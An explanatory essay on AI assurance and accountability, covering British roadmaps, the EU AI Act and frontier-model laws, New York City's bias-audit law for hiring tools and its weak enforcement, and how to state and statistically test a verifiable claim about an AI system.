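# AI assurance: showing outsiders that an AI system is run responsibly, and improving it from what the checks find

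## What AI assurance is and whom it answers to

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system and how an organisation runs it, then communicating the results to people who must decide whether to trust it. Those people might be a regulator, a hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool, a company's own board, or a job applicant whom software has rejected. Most of them lack the access or expertise to inspect the system themselves, so they depend on evidence that someone else gathers and vouches for.

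The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, where independent auditors check a company's accounts so that investors don't have to rely on what the directors say. Cyber security and quality management borrowed the model, and the British government has been trying since 2021 to grow an industry that does the same for AI. People who promote assurance usually expect it to make organisations answer to outsiders for what their systems do, and to make the systems better. These are different jobs, and much of the difficulty comes from trying to do both with one set of checks.

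The British definition of AI assurance has three parts: measuring, evaluating and communicating. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) gives the invented example of a growing company that has trained an AI system to sift job applicants. Measuring means gathering data on how the system behaves, including documents about its design and management as well as numbers. In the example, an auditor gets access to the company's data and systems and finds that the software is more likely to pass candidates who live in a certain area. Evaluating means judging that result against an agreed benchmark. A skew by home address isn't obviously unfair, but addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the auditor treats it as a possible bias. Measurement can't determine how much skew is tolerable, so somebody has to have set a threshold.

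Communicating means getting the result to people who can use it, through a report, a dashboard or perhaps eventually a certificate. In one of the same guide's examples, a waste company assesses the likely effects of an AI sorting system and publishes what it found. In another, consultants check a bank's mortgage model and give their report to the bank. Both count as assurance, although only the waste company shares its findings with outsiders.

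AI assurance should raise people's trust in a system only where the system merits it, and lower it elsewhere. The extended version of *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust means that people rely on something, and trustworthiness means that it deserves their reliance. People may trust a bad system and suffer for it, or distrust a good one and lose the benefit of using it. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) takes much the same view, describing assurance as yielding "justified confidence" that a system works in a trustworthy way and as claimed.

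### The parts of an engagement

Accountants call a single piece of assurance work an engagement. CDEI adopted their five elements of an engagement: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

The responsible party is the organisation that answers for what is being examined, in this case the hiring company. The checker, whom accountants call the "practitioner", carries out the examination. The intended users are the people who will rely on the result. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), requires at least one intended user besides the responsible party, because otherwise the organisation would only be reassuring itself. That user can be the company's own board when its managers are the responsible party, so an engagement can satisfy the accountants' rules without anyone outside the company seeing the result.

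The subject matter must be something different people could assess in the same way. "The share of applicants in each age group whom the sifting software passed last year" would do, but "whether the software is fair" is a poor candidate. Criteria are the requirements against which the checker judges the subject matter. They may come from law, or the parties may write them for particular users, but ICAEW wants them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and AI assurance is often weakest in its criteria because many of the technical standards are still new.

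Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Ten thousand test applications would be little use as evidence if they looked nothing like the company's real applicants. The opinion comes last. It is the checker's written conclusion on whether the system meets the criteria. Accountants give an opinion with either limited assurance or reasonable assurance, the stronger level, which requires more evidence.

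Publishing a report on a company's website makes all this harder, because people who had no part in the engagement will read it and may not understand what it was for. According to ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, a checker should accept such work only if it can identify a typical user, such as "investors", because otherwise it may be impossible to tell whether the criteria are suitable. "The public" is a much vaguer group than investors. A rejected applicant, a civil liberties group and a rival software company want to know different things about a hiring tool, and no single set of criteria will obviously serve them all.

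### Who does the checking

An organisation carries out a first-party check itself. In another of the British government's cases, an online education platform has its internal audit staff assess the risks of using AI to personalise videos. A customer carries out a second-party check, for example by testing a vendor's system before signing the contract. An independent body carries out a third-party check.

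Definitions of a third-party assessor differ on what the assessor must be independent of. For formal conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets specified requirements, the UK government describes a checker who is independent of the product and has "no user interest" in it, which rules out the buyer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, sets a lower bar. It counts anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include a colleague from another department. NTIA, the US agency, refers to a "contracted second party", which seems to make hired consultants second parties. A consultancy that a bank pays to check its mortgage model is therefore a third party under the UK definition but could well be a second party under NTIA's.

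The label on a report doesn't reliably show how independent the checker was. Knowing who hired the checker doesn't help much either, since either the responsible party or the users may do so. ICAEW wants checkers to demonstrate their independence in every case.

### What accountability requires

A sound opinion from an independent checker still doesn't make an organisation accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens criticised the loose use of the word and defined accountability more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

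Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential to accountability, because it separates being held to account from giving out information at one's own discretion. The consequences can be fines, but a lost career or a ruined public image also counts. The forum needn't impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone is not enough for accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it.

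Set against that definition, a published assurance report covers less than its readers may suppose.

| Part of accountability | What a published report supplies |
|---|---|
| An actor | The name of the responsible party, if the report is clear about who runs the system |
| A forum | Readers, but no particular body with the task of scrutinising the organisation |
| A duty to explain | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the report; a volunteer can stop publishing |
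| Explanation and justification | Facts about the system, and reasons for the organisation's choices if it gives them |
| Questions | Material for asking them, but nobody who has to reply |
| Judgement | The checker's opinion on the criteria, which is narrower than a forum's verdict on the conduct |
| Consequences | None directly, though bad publicity may follow |

NTIA makes a similar distinction. It calls information flows and evaluations "accountability inputs" and leaves the consequences to regulators, courts and the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote in a comment to the agency that assessments "are themselves not a form of accountability".

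How much this matters depends on what people can do with the findings. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a British parliamentary committee, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that many of the country's regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them, and that some people whom AI harms will get no redress. The committee had heard of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Even if an employer published an entirely candid report on such a system, the worker would be no better off without somewhere to take the report.

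Outsiders can also struggle to work out who should answer for a decision that many people handled, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. With AI, several of those people work for other companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to spot the risks.

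Bad publicity is a partial exception. Bovens counts it as a consequence, and the UK government gives avoiding it as a reason to do assurance. A damning report could hurt a company even if no regulator acts. But this only works if the company's customers care, and a company that commissioned the report voluntarily may be able to keep it private.

### "Assurance" or "audit"

Specialists disagree about what to call this work, and partly about how punitive it should be. Kim and colleagues distinguish assurance from audit on three grounds. They say that audits look at a system's outcomes, while assurance also looks at the processes that produced them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, but assurance continues throughout the system's life. Audits are also more punitive, focusing on what is wrong and which rule it breaks, whereas assurance is constructive and involves working with the people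 concerned to reduce risks. An audit can be a large part of assurance.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers acknowledge that others use "audit" and "assurance" differently. Birhane and colleagues write of "ecosystem audits" that include the design and deployment process, and Raji and colleagues describe an audit that companies carry out on themselves from start to finish. Both would be assurance in the Carnegie Mellon vocabulary. NTIA distinguishes audits from other evaluations by their independence, and says they may examine performance, process or both. In the British hiring case, the auditor stays on to help the developers fix the problem, so even that audit is hardly punitive.

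Kim and colleagues trace their distinction to business accounting, which supports only part of it. In ICAEW's scheme, an audit of the accounts provides a degree of assurance, so audit can be treated as part of assurance. But the five elements do not require assurance to be constructive or continuous, and an engagement can be a single visit that ends in an unwelcome opinion. The Carnegie Mellon group says it chose the gentler sense of the word to emphasise a proactive, improvement-minded and potentially voluntary approach. As assurance moves towards voluntary help, it loses more of the obligation and consequences that Bovens thought essential.

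### Candour and its price

In principle, answering to outsiders and improving the system should go together. Bovens describes a "learning perspective" in which the prospect of sanctions pushes organisations to look for better ways of working, and others in the same position learn from their public accounts what works and what doesn't. But Bovens also warns that too much emphasis on policing integrity can make organisations so devoted to procedure that it hinders reflection.

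A year later Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, gathered the complaints of officials and scholars who thought this had already happened. One is the "accountability trap", in which administrators who are measured more often and more intensely get better at meeting the measurements but not necessarily at their jobs. Another is that auditors who publish mostly negative findings give journalists and political opponents material for "cheap shots", and people who expect that treatment develop defensive routines. Bovens and his colleagues did not try to establish how common these problems are, and they noted that too little accountability has historically been the bigger worry. They were writing about government, so applying their work to AI companies is an analogy.

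The worry that candour could hurt a company seems fair. Suppose the hiring company's engineers notice, before any auditor does, that its system's results are skewed by home address. Writing this down plainly is the first step towards fixing it, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the document against the company. Some firms are already wary of sharing information with checkers they have hired themselves, so being open with the public must be harder still. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons for this wariness, along with the fear that sharing too much will put a system's security at risk.

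A company can restrict the report to named users, which makes it easier to be frank but keeps the findings from everyone else. Or it can hire one firm to help and another to judge. ICAEW gives a reason to use separate firms. It warns of a "self-review threat" when a checker advises a client ahead of a formal engagement, and tells checkers not to design or implement controls. The auditor that helped in the hiring case would face this threat if it came back next year to give an opinion, because it would be reviewing some of its own work.

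### The British roadmaps

Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to turn these ideas into an industry, and its two roadmaps give a rough measure of progress. In the short version of the first, published in December 2021, CDEI set out a vision of a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years. It named six areas that needed work: demand, the market, standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. At the time, demand was limited and centred on topics that threatened reputations. The market was fragmented and mostly served developers, and it was unclear which model of professional regulation would suit it.

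The market had grown by the time of the second roadmap, in September 2025. The UK government counted more than 524 companies, about 12,500 jobs and roughly £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and forecast £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption were reduced. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market. The quality of the assurance on sale was unclear, and none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government considered certifying assurance processes or accrediting firms, but judged the market too immature for either to deliver much yet and chose to start with the people who do the work. It planned to convene a consortium to begin building a profession, with auditing as one specialism and a likely starting point, and to put £11 million into new assurance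 methods.

The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing, for an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists its tasks, which include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that checkers need from the companies they examine. All three were still in progress in September, when the trade association techUK noted in *One year on* (2026) that the field had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards. Britain is still working out how customers can tell a good checker from a bad one. In 2021 CDEI thought the industry could be worth "multiple billions" of pounds to the economy; the 2024 figure was about one billion.

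## What regulators, buyers and the public ask to see

Regulators, buyers and the public ask different questions about the same system. If software screens job applicants, a regulator wants to know whether it complies with the law. A company considering licensing it wants to know whether it will find good staff without causing legal trouble, and an applicant it rejects wants to know whether the decision was fair. The regulator can usually demand documents and impose fines, while the applicant may not know that software was involved.

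### Regulators and high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, has one of the longest lists of demands, and its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift, can also be high-risk. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market.

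Under the Act, the vendor of a hiring tool has to write technical documentation before selling it. This file explains what the tool is for, how the vendor built and tested it, what data went into it and how people can oversee it. The vendor keeps the file for ten years and hands it to the authorities if they ask, but the public doesn't see it.

The vendor must also complete a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. For a hiring tool, the vendor does this itself, so it is a first-party check. Some biometric systems need a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to do these assessments. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that type of product.

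Once the tool is in use, the vendor has to keep collecting data on how it performs and report serious incidents. The deadline is normally 15 days after the vendor learns of the incident, or ten if someone has died. Breaches of fundamental rights law count as serious incidents, so the vendor could have to report a tool that systematically discriminated against older applicants. The buyer must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

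The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted one in July 2026. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, which left companies without an agreed way to show that they met the requirements.

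The high-risk rules are less strict for older systems. If a vendor puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A vendor can also decide for itself that its system isn't high-risk even though it belongs to a listed field, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. It must then document its reasoning, which the authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement for these systems. The final law kept it, on the grounds that it is crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but vendors no longer have to include a summary of why they think they are exempt. Regulators can still see from the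 database which companies have claimed the exemption.

If the authorities are dissatisfied, they can order a company to fix a system or take it off the market. Most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually takes over from national authorities. It can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and must publish its decisions.

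### Regulators and frontier developers

Separate rules cover the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Regulators worry more that these models could help someone build a biological weapon, or that their developers could lose control of them, than that they could produce a skewed shortlist.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework for assessing and limiting severe risks. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still show some other way that it complies with the Act.

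California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large frontier developers must publish their safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

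New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

All three regimes let the developer write much of the framework the regulator will judge it by. A company that breaks its own published commitments can face a penalty, which gives the regulator something definite to enforce but also gives the company a reason to promise little.

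### Buyers

Buyers have more practical concerns. An employer choosing between hiring tools wants to know which one works best on applicants like its own, whether it can use the tool legally, and who pays if something goes wrong. It typically sends vendors a questionnaire and may also ask for test results or a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

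Buyers want comparable answers because they have to choose between products. Suppose one vendor reports that its hiring tool agrees with human recruiters 92% of the time, and another reports that its customers' staff turnover fell by 15%. Both figures may be true, but an employer can't use them to rank the two products. Two accuracy figures would be little better if the vendors had tested on different kinds of applicants. The employer may also need to reuse the answers when its own board or a regulator asks why it chose that tool.

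*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% agreed that they felt comfortable demonstrating that the AI their organisation develops or deploys complies with existing UK regulations. Almost all were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 62% were familiar with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Just 37% knew about model cards, which are short summaries of a model's purpose, performance and limits, so most buyers are unlikely to ask for one.

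DSIT also found that sectors and countries use different frameworks and terms for the same things. Some British customers now look to foreign laws when buying assurance, including the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools. This seems sensible because a law that prescribes a test should produce results in a standard form, although the results under New York's law have been less standard than expected.

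A dissatisfied buyer can take its money elsewhere, a threat that is serious before it signs the contract but much weaker once its staff depend on the product.

### The public

Members of the public rarely get to send a questionnaire. They depend on what organisations publish, and on having somewhere to complain.

Some governments publish an algorithm register, a list of the automated tools they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched city registers in 2020, and the UK expects central government departments to publish records of their tools in a standard format. New York City publishes a yearly list under Local Law 35. City & State (2026) quoted a city spokesman as saying that the March edition documented a record number of tools, but the city relies on its agencies to report what they use. State auditors had criticized this sort of arrangement three years earlier, finding that each agency had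 developed its own approach to AI and calling the results "ad hoc and incomplete" (City & State, 2023). A longer list could mean better reporting or more use of AI, and readers can't tell which without knowing what the agencies left out.

The AI Act adds some rights for individuals. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. Anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain it, though this right will have little effect for hiring tools until the high-risk rules start.

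The UK government commissioned a study of what the public wants to see, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024). The research agency recruited 35 people with varied backgrounds and attitudes to technology, and each took part in two online focus groups a week apart. The first covered AI, trust in other products and initial reactions to the idea of assurance. In the second, the researchers tested the vocabulary of assurance on four uses of AI: self-driving cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and facial recognition for unlocking phones.

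None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance", but they grasped the idea quickly by comparing it with car safety tests or financial regulation. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent, expert body to do it, and didn't trust developers to judge their own products because developers profit from them. By that standard, the self-assessment that the AI Act allows for hiring tools would offer little reassurance.

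"Safety testing", "risk assessment" and "legally compliant" reassured people, but some of the field's favourite terms did badly. "Conformity assessment" and "bias audit" sounded like jargon. "Trusted third party", a phrase close to the title of the government's roadmap, struck one participant as "a bit wishy-washy" and left people unsure whether it meant an independent body or a business.

Most participants didn't want the details. They trusted everyday products because of a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a mark such as the British Lion on eggs, and they liked the idea of a similar certificate for AI. For most of them, knowing that a product was certified would be enough, except for uses they thought risky or simply disliked. Several people wanted to see others use a self-driving car before they got into one, even if it had a certificate.

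A study of thirty-five people can't show how common these views are in Britain. The researchers also warn that participants asked for more information after discussing the terms at length, and that the same people already used voice assistants and facial recognition without asking for it. Still, the finding about certificates is a little worrying, because if people treat a certificate as a reason to stop asking questions, a careless certifier could reassure them as well as a careful one, provided it looked official. When DSIT reported later that year, Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

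Participants also raised accountability, and one man complained that "there's no route to question if you need to challenge something." But few worried about bias, and most struggled to see how technology could produce unfair outcomes in, for example, a job application. This is a problem for any law that expects job applicants to protect themselves by reading statistics about bias.

### New York City's disclosure law

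New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

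The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool passes 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law.

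The hope was that publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, make employers worry about lawsuits, and prompt vendors to improve their products.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators test whether applicants could find the information at all. The sample was 391 employers, drawn mostly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates and from a list of top internship providers. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

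| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit report and a notice. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. But the audit reports are supposed to be public, and the researchers could find one for fewer than 5% of the employers.

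### How discretion hid non-compliance

The law lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so the study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking it.

A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two companies could therefore license identical software and have different obligations. A company that counts the score as 51% of the decision needs an audit, while one that counts it as 40% and an interview as 60% doesn't. Outsiders can't see these weights, and a company that decides it is exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

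When a student found nothing, there were several possible explanations. The employer might not use such a tool, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It might never have heard of the law. Or it might have paid for an audit, disliked the results and not published them. Only some of these are violations, and the public can't tell whether an employer is complying. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they didn't know how many the law covered.

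The employers' replies support this explanation. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its behaviour in a way that a search for audit reports couldn't reveal.

Some employers probably hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the team found were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test, and several audit firms had clients who paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

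A cautious lawyer might well have advised an employer not to publish its ratios. Posting a poor ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants' lawyers, and no federal body had promised leniency to employers that published. The fine for not publishing was at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

### What the published audits contain

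The audits that employers did publish were hard to use. The city keeps no central collection, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In this larger set, 53% of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is low. The 53% figure also shows that some employers were willing to publish unflattering results.

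Missing data on race and sex was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given one or the other, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could change the results. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). Suppose that in the example above another 100 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 / 200, or 0.2, and their impact ratio to 0.4. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the women's rate would rise to 140 / 200, or 0.7. Women would then have the highest selection rate, and the men's impact ratio would be 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

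On that extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could actually have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants wouldn't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%, which is still high enough to cast doubt on a reported pass.

Merging data causes a different problem, because it can hide disparities. Auditors may combine records from different jobs and from several employers that use the same tool. For example, a tool might pass 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse work, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office work. Each job on its own has an impact ratio of 0.6. Across both jobs, the tool passes 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance on this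 point because its worked example appears to merge all the data.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave auditors largely free to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function. The law defines an impact ratio by comparing each group with the most selected one, so the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. A buyer comparing two vendors by their New York audits might therefore have been comparing ratios calculated in different ways.

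### The enforcer under review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) handles enforcement and has relied mainly on complaints. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that skipped the audit. But applicants can complain only if they know a tool was involved, and those with the most to complain about may not know, because their employer posted no notice.

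In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025, and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

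The comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that the department had reviewed. The department had found one instance of non-compliance among them. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances, including problems with the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. Some of these may involve the same company, and nobody has established that all of them were violations.

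Even so, checking these companies was the easy part of the department's job, because researchers had already identified all 32 as having published an audit. The department missed problems in documents that anyone could read, and its review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

It isn't clear whether the department could have investigated those employers proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller concluded proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The law makes such evidence very hard to find, so its absence is a weak defence.

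The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported. Employers that have privately decided they are exempt can therefore probably continue to say nothing, unless the department changes its mind, which it may. In November 2026 WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under a new commissioner, with more money and staff, though the warning was about the department's work in general.

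New York's experience suggests that a disclosure law needs a way to identify the organisations that disclose nothing. The EU tries to do this by requiring vendors that claim an exemption to register. A city could require every employer that uses hiring software to report that it does, and to state whether it thinks the law covers the software. Employers could still give self-serving answers, but a regulator would have a list of answers to check.

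The table sets out what each audience can ask for and what it can do about a bad answer.

| Audience | Question | Acceptable evidence | Available sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU authorities, for high-risk systems | Does the system meet the Act's requirements, and does it still meet them in use? | Technical documentation, conformity assessment, monitoring data and incident reports | Orders to fix or withdraw the system; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
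| Regulators of frontier developers | Has the developer planned for severe risks and kept to its plan? | Safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports | EU: up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York City's DCWP | Has an independent auditor tested the hiring tool in the past year? | Published audit summary and notices to candidates | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
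| Buyers | Will it work for us, and is it better than the alternatives? | Test results on a common measure, questionnaire answers and relevant certificates | Refusing to buy; after signing, whatever the contract allows |
| The public | Who checked this, and what can I do if it treats me unfairly? | A mark from an independent expert body, a register entry or an explanation of the decision | Complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity; avoiding the system where there is a choice |

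## Gathering evidence and saying how much it shows

The claim "We operate AI responsibly" is hard to check because almost nothing would count against it. If a company found that its hiring tool had rejected every applicant over 50, it could replace the tool and cite the replacement as proof of responsibility. Assurance needs a claim that evidence could show to be false. The UK government writes of "verifiable claims to which organisations can be held accountable".

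### A claim that can fail

Suppose a city buys a system that reads benefit applications and sorts them by urgency. Caseworkers deal with urgent applications within two days, such as one from a family about to lose its home, while others can wait six weeks. The worst mistake the system can make is to put an urgent application in the slow queue. The city therefore replaces "we use this system responsibly" with the narrower claim that the system sorts at most 1% of urgent applications as non-urgent.

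| Part of the claim | The city's version |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Of the claims received from January to June that meet the city's written definition of "urgent", the system sorts at most 1% as non-urgent |
| Evidence | A random sample of urgent claims from those months; two experienced caseworkers decide which claims are urgent without seeing the system's answer |
| Person responsible | The city's head of benefits, who can suspend the system |

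The person responsible works for the city because the city, as the buyer, is accountable to claimants for how the system affects them. This person can also switch the system off, which helps because someone who could only pass complaints to the vendor could be held responsible for very little.

The error rate depends heavily on who defines "urgent". If the definition were "whatever the system marks as urgent", the error rate would always be zero. Real audits can have a similar problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but many of its duties are vaguely worded. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that the accounting firm EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook, and added Facebook's own definitions where Facebook had them. For example, one duty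 concerns users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's definition started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block.

Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves, because otherwise they only check whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. Auditors who did so would sometimes disagree with each other, which Holznagel considers an advantage. Publishing the company's definitions still did some good, because an outsider can object to "seven in a year" much more easily than to "frequently".

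A system can also meet a single criterion without being useful. A system that marked every claim as urgent would never miss an urgent one, so the city needs a second limit, perhaps that the system marks no more than a quarter of claims as urgent. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for either limit. If one claim in ten is urgent, a system that sends everything to the slow queue is right 90% of the time but misses every urgent claim.

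### How many cases to check

Suppose the city checks a sample of urgent claims and finds that the system sorted them all correctly. Whether this supports "at most 1%" depends on the sample size, because a bad system can get a small sample right by luck.

Call the system's true error rate *p*. The chance that it sorts one urgent claim correctly is 1 − *p*. If the claims are independent of each other, the chance that it sorts *n* of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The city wants this chance to be small when *p* is as high as 1%, and the usual convention is 5%:

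(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the sample size:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the city needs 299 urgent claims with no errors. If it had said only that the error rate was at most 5%, it would need 59.

The same formula is useful in medicine when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, rearrange it to find the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* cases without an error, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but only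 if readers also consider how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Statisticians would say that 299 correct claims, with no errors, give the city 95% confidence that the system's error rate is below 1%. This means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the true error rate is below 1%.

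A good system can also fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the city's stated limit, it has only a 22% chance of handling 299 urgent claims without a mistake. The city can allow a few errors if it checks more claims.
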